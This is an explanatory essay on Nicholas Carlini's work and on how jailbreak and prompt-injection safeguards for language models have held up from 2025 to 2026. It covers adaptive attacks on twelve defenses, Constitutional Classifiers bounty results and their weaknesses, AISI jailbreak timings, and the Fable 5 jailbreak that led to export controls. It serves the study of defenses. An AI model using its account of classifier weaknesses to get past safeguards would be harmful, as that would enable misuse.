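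Carlini compared the protection these tools offer to encryption with a 70-bit key, which is better than no encryption but will only delay someone who really wants the data. The comparison is generous, because the attack on Glaze took less work than searching through the key's roughly $10^{21}$ possible values. Elsewhere in the interview, he said that cryptographers expect 128 bits of security, while the best defenses for image classifiers work about half the time, which amounts to one bit.

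The comparison with virus scanners also has a weakness. An updated scanner protects the same computer from then on, whereas an updated version of Glaze protects new pictures but not the older copies that may survive in internet archives, where the artist cannot treat them again. Nor does the warning on the Glaze website fully answer the criticism that the tool gives false security. The warning covers only the possibility that a future algorithm might defeat Glaze, and Hönig and colleagues found that existing ones already could.

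The case for publishing seems stronger here. The tools had millions of downloads and heavy press coverage, so many artists were presumably making decisions based on them. The Glaze team also used its advance warning to improve the product. Publishing harmed artists who had already posted their work, but a longer waiting period would have done little for them.

### Leaving DeepMind

Carlini was working at Google DeepMind when the Glaze paper came out. On March 5, 2025, he announced that he was leaving after seven years at Google. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) based the decision on two beliefs about publication. He believed that research on security and on flaws in machine learning should be open by default, because the field has a lot to learn quickly and researchers need to learn from one another. He also believed that scientific papers should report scientific results to scientists,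 without "the puff of a PR release" or the hedging of a legal document.

Carlini wrote that DeepMind's leadership did not share these beliefs and that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years. Outsiders might not have noticed because he kept publishing, but he said he managed this only because he was willing to push papers through regardless of the rules. He praised his colleagues and immediate managers and directed his complaint at the people above them.

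Carlini had given his Google colleagues the details but saw no compelling public interest in publishing them. His post names no paper that DeepMind blocked and no rule that he objected to, so his complaint is hard to assess and hard for DeepMind to answer. DeepMind did not stop all such work, since his 2024 model-stealing study included an attack on PaLM-2, one of Google's own models. This is consistent with his complaint, which was about how hard he had to push.

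Carlini spent several months choosing between three options: founding a nonprofit for security research, taking a university post, and joining Anthropic. He had planned much of the nonprofit and had several interested funders, but he considered the university post only briefly. He chose Anthropic mainly because he thought he could have the most influence in the near term at a company that trains large models, where he might affect their design before release. He also believed he was better at technical work than at advising people, which is much of what a professor or the head of a nonprofit does. The choice was also easy to reverse. If Anthropic turned out to be terrible, he could leave after two months and affect only himself, whereas in either of the other jobs he would have had to stay two or three years to be fair to donors and colleagues.

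Carlini expected people to ask why he would leave one big AI company for another. He answered that what matters is what the people in a company want and what its procedures make easy or hard, since companies themselves do not want anything. He had spent well over 20 hours talking to people at Anthropic, from the founders to junior researchers. They told him that safety should not be a competitive advantage, so the company treated it as research and published it. Anthropic did not count training the best models or designing products as research in this sense, and it kept that work private.

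Carlini admitted that he had received some special treatment and did not know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. They also came from a company that was hiring him, so they are better evidence of what Anthropic would allow one well-known researcher than of its rules for everyone. He wrote, "Never trust a company completely," and committed to only one year. He did not expect full artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, within two or three years. But he was very unsure, and said that if it began to look possible he should probably rethink the whole decision.

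### Openness and Project Glasswing

The year ended around March 2026, and Carlini stayed at Anthropic. In June the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) relayed a report that Carlini was one of three Anthropic employees due to meet the US Commerce Department about the export controls that had taken the company's newest models offline. The profile *Nicholas Carlini* from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, describes his work at Anthropic as studying "what bad things you could do with, or do to, language models."

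Carlini spent most of his career attacking models. In 2026 he turned to the harm people could do with them, and used Claude to look for vulnerabilities in ordinary software. FreeBSD, a free operating system, credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic," according to the forum thread *Claude Code cracks FreeBSD within four hours*. A model that can find such bugs reduces the difference Carlini used to see between attacking ordinary software, bug by bug, and attacking machine learning models.

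Bugs of this kind suit coordinated disclosure, because developers can fix them before the finder publishes. It is less clear how openly to share the model that finds them. In April 2026, under a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave only security researchers early access to its new model, Claude Mythos. Willison wrote that the restriction sounded necessary to him.

The career post suggests one way to reconcile this with openness by default. Carlini wanted the science of security to be public but accepted that Anthropic would not publish its work on models and products. Under Glasswing, Anthropic restricted access to a model, but researchers could still publish the flaws they find with it once developers have fixed them. Giving defenders a head start also resembles the waiting period in coordinated disclosure.

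The distinction is harder to maintain when the security finding is a model's abilities. How well Mythos finds vulnerabilities is the kind of scientific question Carlini wanted researchers to discuss openly, but people without access to the model cannot check Anthropic's answer. A company that restricts its own model can also decide when to lift the restriction, whereas in coordinated disclosure an outsider sets the company's deadline. Carlini wrote the post 13 months before Glasswing, so it is not his explanation of the program, and he may defend the restriction on other grounds.

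## How the warning fared against language model safeguards, 2025 to 2026

In Vienna, Carlini predicted that researchers would publish defenses for language models without knowing which ones worked. Fifteen months later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) reported attacks on twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defenses had near-zero attack success rates in their designers' own tests, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

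### What a fixed list of attacks can show

Two of the defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, try to stop prompt injections by making the user's own request stand out from other text. When Nasr and colleagues ran a standard set of injections against them, as few as 1% worked, but attacks adapted to the defenses worked more than 95% of the time. The team also held an online competition with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario they faced, although the standard attacks succeeded in none.

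Many designers had tested their defenses on a fixed list of prompts that had worked against earlier models. A designer can keep adding instructions or training until every prompt on such a list fails, but an adaptive attacker will look for a new prompt that the defense misses. Blocking the whole list therefore does not show that a defense is good, although a defense that the old attacks still break is clearly bad.

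Other designers had run a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to their defense. Nasr and colleagues say testing is worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier. Proper testing is also more expensive, because the best jailbreaks still come from skilled people rather than programs.

These results fit the prediction closely. Carlini helped choose the defenses and the attacks, but the team checked every success by hand, which addresses Rando and colleagues' complaint about unreliable automated judges. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of computing power and tested only whether each defense would fail. They did not measure how much work an attack takes, which a company running a chatbot also needs to know.

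### Constitutional Classifiers

The best evidence that a safeguard can make an attacker's work very difficult comes from Anthropic, Carlini's employer. Its Constitutional Classifiers are language models that screen another model's conversations. Anthropic first writes a "constitution" that lists permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes large numbers of example conversations of both kinds, and Anthropic trains the classifiers to tell them apart. In the first design, an input classifier checked the user's prompt and an output classifier checked the reply as the model generated it. After each token, the output classifier estimated whether the whole reply would be harmful, and it cut the reply off if the estimate passed a threshold.

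In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack an early version of the classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To win, a participant had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody got more than six answers with about the same detail as an unprotected model.

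The red-teamers extracted some harmful information, so the system was not robust in the worst case. Sharma and colleagues had set the easier goal of stopping universal jailbreaks. They reasoned that this would remove most of the danger, because an amateur trying to build a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to nearly every question. This is close to Carlini's advice to pick a problem that does not require solving the whole adversarial example problem.

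The early version also refused too many harmless requests. An improved version had modest drawbacks, raising the share of real requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model alone. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the early version, not the improved one.

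Anthropic then opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Four teams won prizes, and one of them passed all eight levels with a single universal jailbreak. The Decoder (2025) reported Anthropic's estimate that participants spent about 3,700 hours before anyone passed every level by any method.

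*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that later testing of the first design produced four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours to find. One weakness was that the output classifier checked the reply without the prompt, so it could miss a harmful reply that looked innocent on its own. The new classifiers check the prompt and reply together. To save money, a probe first checks every conversation and passes only about 5.5% of them to a full classifier. The probe takes very little computation because it uses numbers the chatbot already produces.

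Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs, each with eight questions. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got usable answers to more than five.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Real requests refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for prompt and reply | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
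| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic considers only the last design ready for general use. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, and the one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find. The design wrongly refused at most one request in 2,000, since the refusal rate also counts justified refusals.

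The drop in overhead is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk jailbreaks. If discoveries arrive at random, the chance of seeing one or none at that rate would still be about 12%. The counts of zero universal jailbreaks cover only the bounty program. Experts outside it found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

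Even a successful jailbreak may leave the attacker with a less capable model. Two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tried lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74% to 32% and 49%. This did little to reassure them, because the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

### Outside tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks models from several companies and has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. But Davies (2025) reported in a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that the time its experts needed to find one had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours between two models released six months apart. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI gives the same increase as 40-fold and stresses that it applies only to certain models and kinds of request.

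The 7-hour figure is for biological misuse, where companies have concentrated their efforts. Davies found that a system that took 5 hours to break on biology might take 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Results for the latest models also varied by company, from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. Models with published parameters were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance. The improvement seems to come from companies working on the problem, so there is little reason to expect it from more capable models alone.

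The upward trend did not continue in the 2026 figures. In February, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In April, its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied.

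AISI's most recent figures come from its statement in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a model released on June 9, 2026. Within a few hours, AISI's experts had a jailbreak that got the model to answer individual questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a whole one. AISI warned against comparing these times with its results for other models, because the tests were new and the testing period was short. Cybersecurity is also harder to police than biological weapons, because defenders make many of the same requests as attackers.

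The same document gives results for both a fixed list of attacks and an adaptive attack. Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on the launch version of the safeguards and got no harmful answers to individual questions. AISI's experts attacked the same version and got such answers within hours. Anyone who saw only the first result would have badly overestimated the safeguards, as Nasr and colleagues would have predicted.

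Anthropic had other encouraging results. A public bounty program drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, and produced two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. But the participants could not automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a refusal, and they attacked an older model with similar safeguards. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, spent about five days trying to apply AISI's automated method and found no universal jailbreak either.

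### When attempts are not free

In an interview in February 2025, Carlini used the example of a defense that works 70% of the time. An attacker who gets four independent tries will succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 0.76.$$

After ten tries, the probability is 97%. If each try has any chance $p$ above zero of succeeding, the probability of at least one success in $n$ tries, $1-(1-p)^n$, approaches 1 as $n$ grows. Only a perfect defense can withstand an attacker who can keep trying forever at no cost, and someone attacking an image classifier on their own computer is roughly in that position.

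A higher refusal rate alone does little to delay an attacker who can keep trying. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor. If tries were independent, an attacker would need eight for a better-than-even chance of success against Astra, up from two against its predecessor.

People who use a chatbot online do not get unlimited free tries. If each attempt takes $c$ in time or money and succeeds with probability $p$, a success takes $c/p$ on average. Getting past the 70% defense takes an average of little more than three attempts, but the single high-risk jailbreak in Anthropic's last design took well over a thousand hours of work.

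The company can also log attempts and ban people. Suppose that each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability $b$. The chance that an account succeeds before it is banned is then

$$\frac{p}{p + b(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and a ban after half of all failures, the attacker's chance of success falls from certainty to 46%. If the company notices only one failure in a thousand, bans add almost nothing to the 70% defense, and the attacker still succeeds 99.8% of the time. But if $p$ is 1 in 198,000, as in the test of Anthropic's last design, the same monitoring cuts the attacker's chance to about 0.5%, and the attacker would need about 200 accounts on average. Bans therefore help most when the safeguard is already strong. Companies use both. OpenAI, for example, looks for misuse after the fact and treats accounts it considers higher-risk more strictly.

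In some ways, these calculations overstate how well the defense works. Real attackers learn from each failure, can open new accounts and may be able to practice on a similar model that nobody monitors. They also need to find a jailbreak only once, and anyone who has it can then use it until the company notices and blocks it. On the other hand, red-teamers can fail thousands of times without losing access, so the hours they report don't reflect whatever protection bans provide.

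### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic had released Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. At first, only partners in Project Glasswing could use Mythos 5. Fable 5 was open to everyone, but its classifiers blocked risky cybersecurity requests and handed them to an older, weaker model.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury secretary about it on June 11, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The next day, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter applying export controls, which restrict the technology that foreigners may receive. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a license before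 giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reported that Carlini flew to Washington for the talks that followed. His remarks to officials are not public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not published its order either.

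Anthropic called the finding a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak." Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic told officials the method was simple and other available models could do the same things, but the officials maintained that the method unlocked dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and all eight models tried could write the same exploit code. Outsiders gave Anthropic some support. A security executive who had seen the research told Fortune (2026) that it was not geared toward attacks. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, also examined the flaw and found the jailbreak easy, Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’*.

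The two sides were using different definitions of failure. In adversarial machine learning, a defense fails if an attacker gets any result it should have prevented. By that definition Fable 5's safeguards had failed, because they were supposed to block the requests. Anthropic instead asked whether the attacker had gained anything dangerous that was unavailable elsewhere. It had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it said Amazon's method had gotten only requests of this kind past them.

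Anthropic's definition makes more sense for deciding whether to withdraw a product. If any jailbreak were grounds for withdrawal, no company could offer a chatbot, since AISI has broken every system it has tested. But officials had some reason to worry about a narrow jailbreak, because it can be a first step. AISI's experts took only about two days to get from single answers to parts of an attack. Anthropic's own standard was also hard to apply. Anthropic wrote in its system card that the classifiers should withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts." Whether they did depends on whether AISI's first success, after a few hours, counts.

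No agreed procedure existed for deciding such questions. While the models were still offline, CNAS, a Washington think tank, wrote that the severity of the jailbreak was still disputed and urged the government to set up a standing process to reproduce and grade such findings. Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reported. One person told WIRED that Fable 5's return would probably depend on fully resolving the jailbreak concerns, but a source close to the administration's thinking told Axios that a change of attitude at Anthropic might be enough.

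The government lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned on July 1, although Mythos 5 was still limited to selected organizations. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

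The new classifier probably did not settle the matter on technical grounds alone. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle the next one. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing center tested the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards were already good enough for the government's testers. The public record includes a patch and a set of promises, but no standard that a safeguard had to meet.

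Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its draft scale grades a jailbreak from 0 to 4 according to how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets a 0 regardless of the other criteria, so Amazon's finding would probably get a 0 if Anthropic's tests are right. The scale would have favored Anthropic in June, and no government has said it will be bound by it.

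In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and reported in its *System Card* (2026) that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak at the highest severity level. The new model's safeguards let every user search source code for vulnerabilities, which is most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to do.
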